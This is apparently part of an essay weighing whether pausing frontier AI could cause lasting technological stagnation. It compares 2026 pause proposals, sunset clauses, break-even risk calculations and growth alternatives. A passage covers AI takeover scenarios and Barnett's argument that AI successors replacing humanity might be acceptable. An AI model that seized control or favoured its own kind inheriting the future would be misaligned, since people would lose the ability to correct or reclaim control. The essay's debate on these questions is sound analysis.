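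Three weeks earlier, on 10 November, Katja Grace of AI Impacts had taken the opposite view in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She wrote that if people stopped AI development, the risk of not starting again for an extremely long time would be low. She compared those who worry about this risk to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out, in case he can never get warm again. She reasoned that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. She also suspected that the worriers trust the present generation to make good decisions much more than they trust later ones.

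Grace said she had written these points very quickly, and she didn't discuss investment or the precedents. Her remark about forgetting isn't a complete answer, since Germans haven't forgotten how useful reactors are. But she was talking about an extremely long time, and the precedents have lasted decades at most. Someone could accept both her view and much of wolajacy's by expecting a pause to last twenty years longer than planned, but not two thousand.

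Barnett and Grace would have to disagree about whether the pressure to lift a pause fades over time. If governments have a 5% chance of lifting a pause each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting more than ten years, which would satisfy Barnett's definition, but only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If people gradually get used to life without advanced AI, so that the 5% chance shrinks by a twentieth of its value every year, the chance that the pause never ends is about 36%. Grace's confidence is justified if the pressure to restart stays roughly constant or grows. Barnett suggests that the citizens of a stable world regime might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable over centuries. But cheaper computing and memories of what AI had been able to do would increase the pressure to restart, at least for the first few decades.

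### The delays that people proposed or adopted in 2026

Most measures that AI companies have adopted or proposed are far too short to cause stagnation, and Anthropic's is the clearest case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

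The effect on AI progress is much smaller because the company's other research continues. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of two to three days in dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. None of them halts training, so they don't need a restart date. His November essay also proposed legislation, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait ends automatically for each model, but in the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei would let a government agency extend it substantially. That is a sensible precaution if the danger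 grows, but the agency could in principle keep extending the wait, which is the kind of power that Barnett worries about.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of waiting periods. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delays it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The required wait is probably longer, because the 60-day wait adds less delay per day than the 14-day one.

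Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, and even training inside companies, if a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Under that rule, a model would apparently go ahead unless officials stopped it. A regulator with too few staff could therefore fail to stop dangerous models, whereas in a system that requires approval first, the same shortage would delay safe ones. For anyone worried about stagnation, it matters a great deal whether a model can go ahead when the regulator does nothing.

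A bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The pause has no end date. A government that wanted to end it could set up the department within a year or two, but opponents of AI could prolong it by refusing to fund the department or by holding up its rules.

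The same bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who broke the ban. This part is more relevant to stagnation. Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover most of what economists mean by AI that can restart growth. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but those would have to come from weaker or more specialized models.

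*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of AI companies support it. Even if it passed, a later Congress could repeal it. A permanent ban in one country would also do little to stop AI elsewhere, which is why the bill directs the government to seek international agreements.

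Pauses under international plans would last much longer than anything the companies have proposed. Lifland wants a slowdown until researchers know with high confidence how to build advanced AI safely. One of the two plans he recommends is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group Yudkowsky founded, published in November 2025. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and ban research towards superintelligence until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. The length of either pause would depend on how fast safety research goes.

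Alexander would prefer a global pause during which people could work on alignment or on ways to make humans more intelligent, or else "fortify" the pause so that it can last indefinitely. Some people who argue for a pause therefore want at least to keep open the option of an endless one, so accelerationists are not inventing the idea.

| Measure | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | The company's decision |
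| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days for each new frontier model | Ends automatically |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60–90 days for each much stronger model | Ends automatically, unless an agency extends it |
| Sanders–Casar pause | No limit | A new department's safety rules |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Permanent | Only a new law |
| Data center moratorium | No limit | Only a new law that expressly ends it |
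| Global pause | Perhaps decades | Enough confidence in safety, or nothing |

### Sunset clauses and conditional pauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. The data center bill's moratorium would instead continue until Congress passed another law to end it. In the United States, a new law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority of senators could keep the moratorium in place by blocking its repeal. If the bill had a sunset clause, the same minority could end the moratorium by blocking its renewal.

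Sunset clauses sometimes work as intended. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. But renewal can become routine. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve genetically edited embryos. The restriction is in a spending law and lasts only one year at a time, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it with little debate.

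A sunset clause can still shorten a pause greatly. If lawmakers vote every year and have an 80% chance of renewing the pause each time, it has an 11% chance of lasting more than ten years, compared with 60% in the earlier example, where governments had a 5% chance of lifting it each year. The 80% figure is a guess, and renewal would be more likely if most voters feared AI.

People who put AI risk first have good reasons to dislike a pause with a fixed end date. It might end before researchers have solved the safety problem, and companies could stockpile chips to use on the day it expires. Lawmakers could reduce the danger from stockpiling by replacing the pause with a limit that rises in steps. But they can't rule out ending the restrictions too early without giving up the certainty that makes a sunset clause attractive to people who fear stagnation.

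A conditional pause begins or ends when a specified event happens. A company might promise to stop training if its models pass a certain threshold of danger, or to resume if its rivals don't stop too. Irving defends the second kind, but acknowledges that it requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they rarely do. If a rival announces a partial slowdown, the company has to decide whether that counts as joining the pause. Lifland's plan to resume development if China is determined to race has a similar condition. A pause of this kind is unlikely to become permanent by accident, because it would continue only while other developers were also holding back.

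The condition for ending a pause determines who can prolong it. If the pause ends when a regulator publishes its rules, the government can control the date. If it ends when experts agree that AI is safe, a few determined skeptics might delay it for decades, and they might be right to do so. A government could combine the two approaches by setting an expiry date and allowing an extension only if an independent panel found the risk still above a stated limit. The panel would have to publish its reasons for each extension, so lawmakers could see whether the risk was falling.

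## Whether stagnation can be reversed and an AI catastrophe cannot

People who put AI risk first often argue that waiting keeps options open, because a stagnant civilization can try again, unlike an extinct or permanently disempowered one. In a similar spirit, the 2025 LessWrong post *What if we just didn't build AGI?* proposes not building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans across most intellectual work, until people are far more confident in it.

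Keeping an option open can be valuable even before research makes anything safer. Suppose superintelligence has either a 2% or a 38% chance of causing a catastrophe, and both are equally likely. Launching now carries an average risk of 20%. People could instead wait for tests to reveal the true figure, then launch if it is 2% or keep working until the risk falls to 20% if it is 38%. The average risk would then be 11%. But waiting for the tests does not lower the risk if leaders would launch whatever the results.

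Some longtermists would welcome a very long wait. MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would avoid irreversible decisions, perhaps for tens of thousands of years, while it works out what to do with its future. The forum post *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes his conditions for it. Existential risk would already be close to zero and people would have far more advanced technology than today, whereas a world that stopped advancing now would have neither advantage.

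### Why one growing society might be enough

MacAskill worries about stagnation but doesn't expect it to last forever, because a single country could end it by restarting progress at any time. In Patel's interview *Will MacAskill*, published before MacAskill's book came out, he imagined thousands of societies of which only one was growing, and said that this one would eventually become the whole economy. If it began with a thousandth of the world's output and grew by 2% a year while the others stood still, it would produce more than all of them combined after about 350 years.

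The endnotes to *What We Owe the Future* add that AGI could make a culture's values permanent, but a stagnating world wouldn't have AGI. Cultures would keep changing over thousands of years until one of them restarted growth.

How convincing this is depends on why growth stopped. If it stopped because of timid institutions or a ban, a single bold country could end the stagnation. If the whole world has too few researchers for ever harder problems, a country with a thousandth of the world's people can't keep growing at 2% by itself. It could catch up with the most advanced countries by copying them, but after that it would stagnate too.

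Past slowdowns lasted for centuries but were regional. A Happier World, a video series that summarizes MacAskill's book, cites ancient Greece after 300 BC and the Islamic world from the twelfth century. According to the endnotes, Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 books in the eighteenth century, while European presses printed a billion. The world kept advancing because Europe did. In a global stagnation, no other region would be left to keep advancing.

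### Why stagnation could still last for millennia

MacAskill's first worry is that the world may be losing its cultural variety. He thinks people already live in a global culture to a significant extent, and if that culture turned against science, there might be no exceptions left. A world government could make this worse, and he told Patel that it might use anti-aging treatments, cloning or AI to preserve its ideology forever.

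The evidence that cultures are converging is mixed. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* points out that MacAskill also describes the present as a time when values are unusually easy to change, which fits poorly with a homogeneous global culture. MacAskill writes in his endnotes that most countries are moving towards Western values, but at such different speeds that some are currently growing further apart.

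Population decline is another obstacle, because a culture that wanted to restart progress might be too small to do it. A country of ten million people that grew by 1% a year would need about 670 years to reach eight billion. MacAskill points out in his endnotes that a larger population would make such a country richer only after hundreds of years, so its people would need some other reason to have large families.

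Disasters could also set civilization back repeatedly, and one collapse would be evidence that collapses are likely. In an example from the endnotes, someone has 90% confidence in a theory that puts the chance of collapse at 1% a century and 10% confidence in a theory that puts it at 40%. The overall chance is then about 5% a century. If civilization collapses and later recovers, that person should raise the estimate to about 33% a century.

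The number of recoveries may also be limited. By the endnotes' estimate, surface coal reserves held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, slightly more than the world got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* interprets MacAskill as saying that there may be enough coal to industrialize only once more.

### How long it might last

MacAskill argues that stagnation could be very long on average even if it would probably be fairly short. He supposes a 90% chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it lasts ten thousand years. The expected length is

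0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

The 10% chance alone contributes a thousand of those years, so the result depends almost entirely on how likely a very long stagnation is.

Lifland estimates that stagnation would last 600 years in expectation, with a less than 2% chance of lasting ten thousand years or more. The world still seems fairly diverse to him, and he thinks stagnation would last only if the world became uniform and stayed that way for millennia. He gives that less than a 5% chance, partly because a stagnant world would have weaker technology for enforcing conformity. He also thinks population decline would correct itself in a diverse world, since groups with high birth rates would come to dominate.

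High birth rates may not last, though. In 1984 the sociologist Rodney Stark predicted that Mormonism would soon rival Islam in worldwide following, more through conversions than births. The birth rate in Utah, the center of the religion, has since fallen below replacement. Lifland's point about enforcement is also weaker if stagnation results from a ban on frontier AI, because governments could still use today's AI for surveillance. But his main argument is strong. Few institutions have lasted even two thousand years, and one that enforced stagnation would have to suppress every exception for ten thousand.

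Lifland finds recurring disasters the most plausible cause of a very long stagnation. He concludes that people who fear such a stagnation should work on preventing disasters and preparing refuges rather than on speeding up technology.

### What could go wrong in the meantime

Even a temporary stagnation can do permanent damage if a catastrophe happens before it ends. Astral Codex Ten compares staying at today's level of technology for millennia to "buying a lot of lottery tickets for world destruction". This point is a better reply to the asymmetry argument than the claim that stagnation never ends.

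According to the endnotes, the danger during stagnation adds to the later danger from new technologies, which people would still face when progress resumed. To make up for the added risk, stagnation would therefore have to leave people better prepared for those technologies.

Lifland thinks stagnation is seven times less likely than MacAskill does and would be about a third shorter, so he thinks MacAskill overrates the resulting extinction risk about tenfold. Multiplying the two factors is reasonable only if the yearly hazard is low. The table compares MacAskill's example with a simple version of Lifland's view, in which 2% of stagnations last ten thousand years and the rest last 408 years. It uses two yearly hazard rates, 0.002%, which is the earlier figure based on Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change, and 0.1%, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume.

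| | MacAskill's example | Version of Lifland's view |
|---|---|---|
| Expected length | 1,180 years | 600 years |
| Chance of catastrophe before it ends, at 0.002% a year | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Chance of catastrophe before it ends, at 0.1% a year | 26% | 35% |

At the higher rate, the stagnation with the shorter expected length is more dangerous. The world can be destroyed only once, so most of the ten thousand years add nothing to the risk. The risk then depends on whether a typical stagnation lasts two centuries or four.

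### Whether an AI catastrophe is always final

People could recover from some AI disasters. An AI might cause a trillion dollars of damage before somebody shut it down, and the shock might make governments more careful. Lifland has some hope of such a warning. Soares, in a review Lifland quotes, suspects that few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone.

A successful AI takeover would be much harder to undo than stagnation. MacAskill points out that it might not kill everyone, but survivors could try again only if they overpowered the AI or it let them. An AI able to seize control could probably keep it. Lifland thinks that more than 90% of takeovers would cause extinction or destroy humanity's potential just as completely.

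Whether that would mean losing everything of value is a separate question. In the passage Lifland quotes, MacAskill writes that the issue is "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues", and leaves open how good an AI civilization would be. Lifland thinks there is at least a 95% chance that a misaligned AI's civilization would be bad.

Barnett has made the most developed case for AI successors. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he compares AIs replacing humanity to each human generation dying and leaving the world to the next. Commenters replied that parents and children share most of their values through genes and culture, whereas an AI may share very few. Barnett answered that developers will train AI on human data, so it won't be an arbitrary alien mind.

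*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives Barnett's reasons for thinking that unaligned AIs could matter morally. Octopuses and humans probably evolved consciousness separately, which suggests that it isn't very rare. An AI with a strange goal might also get real satisfaction from achieving it, much as a person does from buying a luxury watch. Barnett quotes Christiano's opposing view that it is just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations as to children, in which case an automated PepsiCo maximizing its profits might spread through the universe.

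Other people object to replacement even if the successors would be happy. *Why I am not a successionist* prefers a future in which humanity's actual descendants settle other planets, even if expansion is slower and total welfare is lower. It compares AI successors to imaginary llamas that chimpanzees raise for meat. The llamas become intelligent and kind, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. This objection rests on a preference about who inherits the future, so evidence that AIs are conscious wouldn't settle it.

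Barnett argues that people know too little to assume an AI civilization would be worse than a human one, and should suspend judgment. But uncertainty is a reason for caution when only one of the choices is irreversible. If people keep control and later learn that AIs would make better use of the future, they can still hand control over, but they can't take it back from an AI that turns out to have worthless goals.

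Even people who want to hand power to AI care which AIs receive it. In a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions, but only AI that reflects on moral arguments and changes its values in response. He thinks this would be much better than a future run by whatever mix of humans and AIs happens to emerge.

### A break-even comparison

The earlier limits on the chance that a pause becomes permanent, 11% if it halves a 20% AI risk and 1.2% if it cuts the risk only to 19%, follow from a general rule. Let r0 be the risk of permanent catastrophe from launching superintelligence now, and r1 the risk from launching it after a delay. Let q be the chance that the world never gets to that later launch, because stagnation becomes permanent or another disaster destroys civilization first. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − r0. Delay succeeds with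 probability (1 − q)(1 − r1), which is higher when

q < 1 − (1 − r0)/(1 − r1)

If delay cuts the AI risk from 20% to 15%, the limit on q is about 5.9%. The table shows the limit for other starting risks when delay also removes five percentage points. All the numbers are illustrative.

| AI risk now | AI risk after the delay | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% |
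| 50% | 45% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 75% | 20% |

Pessimists about AI should accept a higher risk of stagnation for the same improvement in the chance of success. If the risk of catastrophe is 80%, a launch has a 20% chance of going well, so adding five percentage points raises that chance by a quarter, to 25%.

Suppose a delay has a 10% chance of turning into a long freeze. A freeze counts as permanent if it never ends or if civilization is destroyed before it ends.

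| | 5% of freezes are permanent | 60% of freezes are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.5% | 6% |
| Chance of success if people launch now | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of success if they delay | 84.6% | 79.9% |

Delay is clearly better in the first case and very slightly worse in the second. The better choice changes when about 59% of freezes are permanent.

It is a strong assumption that 60% of freezes would be permanent. If the only danger is a catastrophe before growth restarts, that share requires a hazard rate of 0.2% to 0.4% a year under the earlier assumptions about the length of stagnation. At 0.1% a year, the share is 26% to 35%, so q is 2.6% to 3.5%. A ten-year delay at that rate also carries a 1% risk of catastrophe before anyone knows whether the delay has become a freeze, which raises q to between 3.6% and 4.5%. Delay is still the better choice, but it would not be if it cut the AI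 risk only to 19%.

The limit on q also depends on the value of AI successors. If an AI civilization would be worth half as much as a human one, a takeover loses only half the value of the future. Assuming a permanent freeze is worth almost nothing, the limit for a cut in takeover risk from 20% to 15% then falls from 5.9% to 2.7%. If the AI civilization would be worth 90% as much, the limit is 0.5%. Someone who shares Barnett's view of AI minds should therefore accept much less risk of permanent stagnation.

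The comparison also treats every successful launch as equally good, although a civilization that had recovered from collapse might have very different values from today's. It assumes that whoever launches AI after a freeze would face the same 15% risk, but later generations might know more about safety, or might have lost much of what researchers know now.

The break-even rule's most important omission is the harm to people alive during the delay. Deaths that occur before AI medicine arrives are irreversible too. In the discussion of *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett considered a ten-year pause that halves a 2% risk. By the earlier count of deaths, such a pause could cause far more deaths among people alive today than it prevents. The rule gives the deaths during the pause no weight, so it favors the pause as long as q is below 1%.

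## Ways out of stagnation that do not need faster frontier AI

If governments paused frontier AI for decades, growth could still come from other sources. Companies could make fuller use of today's models, and scientists could build specialized AI for medicine and research. Countries could also train more researchers, or more capable ones, and reform how they fund and regulate research. Most of these changes would raise incomes once, not raise the growth rate forever, so their benefits can be measured in years of ordinary growth. At 2% growth a year, a 10% rise in income equals about five years of growth.

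### Wider use of existing AI

A halt to training would leave the models of 2026 in use. Companies could run more copies as chips got cheaper, fine-tune the models for particular jobs and build better software around them. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (September 2026), Charlie Guthmann asked what share of AI's benefits the world would lose under these conditions, and reported having seen no great analysis of the question.

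One estimate of how much AI could add to growth assumes that AI never improves. In November 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model judge how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would have taken without AI. The company calculated that if the whole US economy adopted such models over ten years, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. Anthropic (2026) cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points because Claude fails at some tasks. The estimate falls to between 0.6 and 0.8 points if the tasks that AI speeds up least hold back the rest of each job. Over a decade, an extra 0.6 to 1.2 points a year would make people about 6% to 13% richer than they would otherwise be, equal to three to six years of growth.

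*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, gives figures that lead to a similar answer. It assumes that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of work, but that people used it in only a tenth of those cases. Based on field trials and leading firms, it puts the gain in each case at 35% to 57%, far below Claude's estimates from its own conversations. If people used AI in every case where it could help, GDP would be roughly 6% to 9% higher than without AI.

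Both results may be too low for a halt that began today, since the usage data are from late 2025 and the models have improved much since then. But the gains have been slow to appear in practice. Fortune (2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that attributes a 1.1% rise in productivity between 2022 and late 2024 to generative AI. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. It grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

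Slow adoption also means much of the benefit of today's models is still to come. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that productivity growth disappointed for years after personal computers became common, and that much of the American revival in productivity growth in the 1990s came from retail. Shops gained by reorganizing around computers they could already buy, and companies could do the same with today's AI during a pause.

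Accelerationists can reply, largely correctly, that these gains stop once everyone has adopted the models. During a pause, companies could still run more copies of the models as researchers, but work that the models can't do would increasingly hold research back. In Korinek and colleagues' economic model, physical tasks limit research so much that even in the most extreme scenario, new ideas from AI-assisted research raise labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030.

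### Specialized AI for medicine and science

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argue that temporary limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall. Companies could move staff and computing power into spreading AI through the economy and into applied tools like AlphaFold, a specialized Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. This assumes that companies would find such work profitable enough, which is uncertain because they now choose to spend heavily on frontier models.

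The best evidence for the accelerationists here comes from a RAND Corporation model of the US economy up to 2045. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents work on their own and can be copied.

| | Average growth of GDP per year | GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| AI as a tool | 2.0% | 1.03 |
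| AI agents | 5.8% | 3.68 |

By this estimate, tools are a poor substitute for agents. Sytsma calculates that giving up agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. A small cut in extinction risk could be worth that much. Charles Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 2.4 times a year's consumption.

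The figures for agents are also much less certain than those for tools. They assume that developers have solved the safety problem, and they depend most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing can support. The model varies that number a thousandfold because there is no direct evidence of its value. Even without any AI, the economy in the model grows by 1.8% a year until 2045, so giving up agents would not lead to stagnation in those twenty years.

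GDP may understate what specialized AI could do for research. Sytsma assumes that AI tools make a human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. If the true figure is 50%, and λ is 1 and β is 3 as in the earlier examples, technology would eventually be 14% more advanced, equal to about seven years of growth. Patients would still have to wait for clinical trials of new medicines.

It may also be hard to keep specialized AI separate from general agents. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen argues that agents outperform tools at most tasks, which gives companies a reason to turn tools into agents. General models can operate specialized ones, too. A narrow system isn't necessarily safe either. In 2025 scientists used Evo, a model trained on genomes, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. A biology model like Evo is unlikely to seize power, but somebody could use one to design a pathogen.

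### More researchers, and abler ones

If the share of people who do research rises tenfold over a century, as in the earlier example, technology ends up a little more than twice as advanced. That equals about 39 years of growth at 2%, more than the gain from any other measure here.

Much of the untapped scientific talent is in poorer countries. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé found that International Mathematical Olympiad contestants from poorer countries went on to produce considerably less mathematics than contestants from rich countries who had scored equally well. With two colleagues, they later estimated that paying for the most talented foreign students to study abroad could raise the scientific output of future generations by 42%.

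Scholarships and visas could have an effect within a few years, because the students already exist. Building schools and universities takes much longer. A child who starts school in 2027 might finish a doctorate around 2050.

Accelerationists can object that the extra researchers would be less able. Sytsma cites a finding that the average ability of researchers fell by 48% as the profession grew, and that this may explain about half of the measured decline in research productivity. This is a good reason not to expect ten times as many researchers to produce ten times the results. But it also suggests that ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as economists had thought. And the finding applies less to countries where many of the most able people never had the chance to become researchers.

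Some people would instead make the next generation more intelligent. Lifland argues that human cloning and genetic enhancement are feasible or nearly so, and that taboos are the main obstacle. He thinks some stagnating countries would break those taboos for the chance to become a world power. Yudkowsky and Soares are interested in enhancement because smarter people might be able to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds superintelligence.

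The simplest method is embryo selection. A couple using in vitro fertilization has several embryos tested and implants the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add 11 or 12 IQ points if genetic prediction became very accurate. In 2019 the geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors then available.

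A small rise in the average score has its largest proportional effect on the number of people with extreme scores. If every child gained 2.5 points and the spread of scores stayed the same, about 70% more people would score above 145. A gain of 11.5 points would raise their number more than ninefold. But if only one couple in a hundred used the method, even the larger gain would raise it by less than 10%.

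Children born in 2030 would hardly affect research before the late 2050s. Enhancement therefore can't help during a pause of ten or twenty years, though it might during one of fifty. Lifland's argument also implies, though he doesn't say so, that a fear of stagnation strong enough to break the taboo on cloning people would probably be strong enough to end a ban on AI.

### Better funding and regulation

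Researchers could also achieve more with the money they have. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary US government grants. The institute funds people instead of specific projects, gives them more time and tolerates early failure. Its researchers produced almost twice as many papers in the most cited 1%.

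If similar reforms doubled the progress from all research, and β were 3, income would eventually be 26% higher, equal to about 12 years of growth. Roughly half of that gain would arrive within 30 years if the number of researchers kept growing by 2% a year. This example is optimistic because the institute chooses exceptional scientists, and nobody knows whether its methods would work as well for everyone else.

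Regulatory reform could bring some benefits sooner. Faster enrollment in clinical trials would help patients waiting for drugs that already exist, and easier permitting would let companies build reactors and power lines that engineers already know how to design.

Accelerationists reply that people have demanded reforms to slow institutions for decades and mostly failed to get them, while AI companies have made rapid progress without asking permission. That is a fair reason to doubt that reform will come quickly. But slow institutions would hold back faster AI too, and if they can be reformed, growth depends less on AI.

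### Speeding up defenses first

These alternatives would change which technologies advance as well as how fast. Ord's idea of differential progress goes back to Bostrom, who called it differential technological development in 2002 and emphasized technologies that protect against dangerous ones.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a related idea in 2023 under the name d/acc. Unchained quotes him saying that the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin 2024), a talk at an Ethereum conference, covers fields including computer security, defense against pandemics, and tools that help the public judge what is true. Buterin objects to both accelerationists and their opponents because he thinks too many of their plans give a small group extreme and opaque power. The idea therefore appeals to people who share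 Thiel's fear of a world authority but also take the dangers of AI seriously.

Decentralized accelerationism is only partly an alternative to slowing AI down. Bitcoinist quotes Buterin's warning of January 2025 that "we can't just accelerate the good" if superintelligence may be as little as five years away. In the essay itself, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) also considers legal liability and, if that isn't enough, a way to cut the world's available computing power sharply for a year or two. Money for defensive technology is also scarce. 80,000 Hours promoted a start-up program based on Buterin's ideas that paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks and could then invest $250,000 in each company, while frontier AI companies spend billions.

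Whether defense can advance separately depends on the field. In cybersecurity, the same model can find flaws for defenders to repair or attackers to exploit. Fist and Khan think defenders may still be able to stay ahead if they get new models first. They consider this much harder in biology, because nobody can patch the human body as quickly as software. But some pandemic defenses are of little use to an attacker. Better masks and cleaner indoor air work against many viruses, and people can develop them without learning how to make a new virus.

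Accelerationists argue that defenders need the strongest AI, so slowing the frontier would weaken them. This argument is most convincing in cybersecurity, and only if attackers can get models that defenders can't. Fist and Khan want the United States to extend its lead in AI, but one reader objected that this seems to require the frontier work they want to be able to slow. Masks, ventilation and research on monitoring existing models don't create this conflict.

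### Is it enough to buy decades?

The table gives the eventual effect of the main measures, using the rough figures above.

| Measure | Gain in income | Worth in years of 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Full use of existing models | 6–13% | 3–6 |
| Tools that make researchers 50% more productive | 14% | 7 |
| Funding reforms that double research results | 26% | 12 |
| Ten times as many researchers | 115% | 39 |

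If all four worked, people would be more than three times as rich as they would otherwise be, a gain equal to about 60 years of growth. Some of the gains overlap and the largest takes a century to arrive, so the total for the next few decades would be much smaller.

None of these measures replaces transformative AI in the long run. Once their gains run out, growth again depends on the size of the population. Enhancement could postpone that limit, but the only obvious ways past it are AI that does research itself or a growing population. Anyone who wants a permanent ban on such AI still has to explain what would sustain growth in later centuries.

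Stagnation justifies haste only if waiting 15 or 30 years would be too dangerous. Measures that keep incomes rising during that time therefore undermine the argument for haste, even if they eventually run out. In the earlier example of a 20% launch risk that research lowers by a tenth each year, a 15-year wait would cut the risk to about 4%, while a background hazard of 0.1% a year would add about 1.5 percentage points. The case for waiting would be much weaker if safety research made little progress, but that objection doesn't depend on stagnation.

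Accelerationists can answer that a society timid enough to halt AI would probably also refuse to reform drug trials or admit more foreign scientists. If Thiel is right that a general fear of technology causes stagnation, the same fear could block all the alternatives. But many people who want to slow AI are enthusiastic about other technologies. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," though the group wants the United States and China to pause frontier research temporarily.

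These alternatives do much less for people who are already old. Wider use of existing AI might make an eighty-year-old's last years more comfortable, but it is very unlikely to give her the centuries of life that Bostrom hopes superintelligence could provide.
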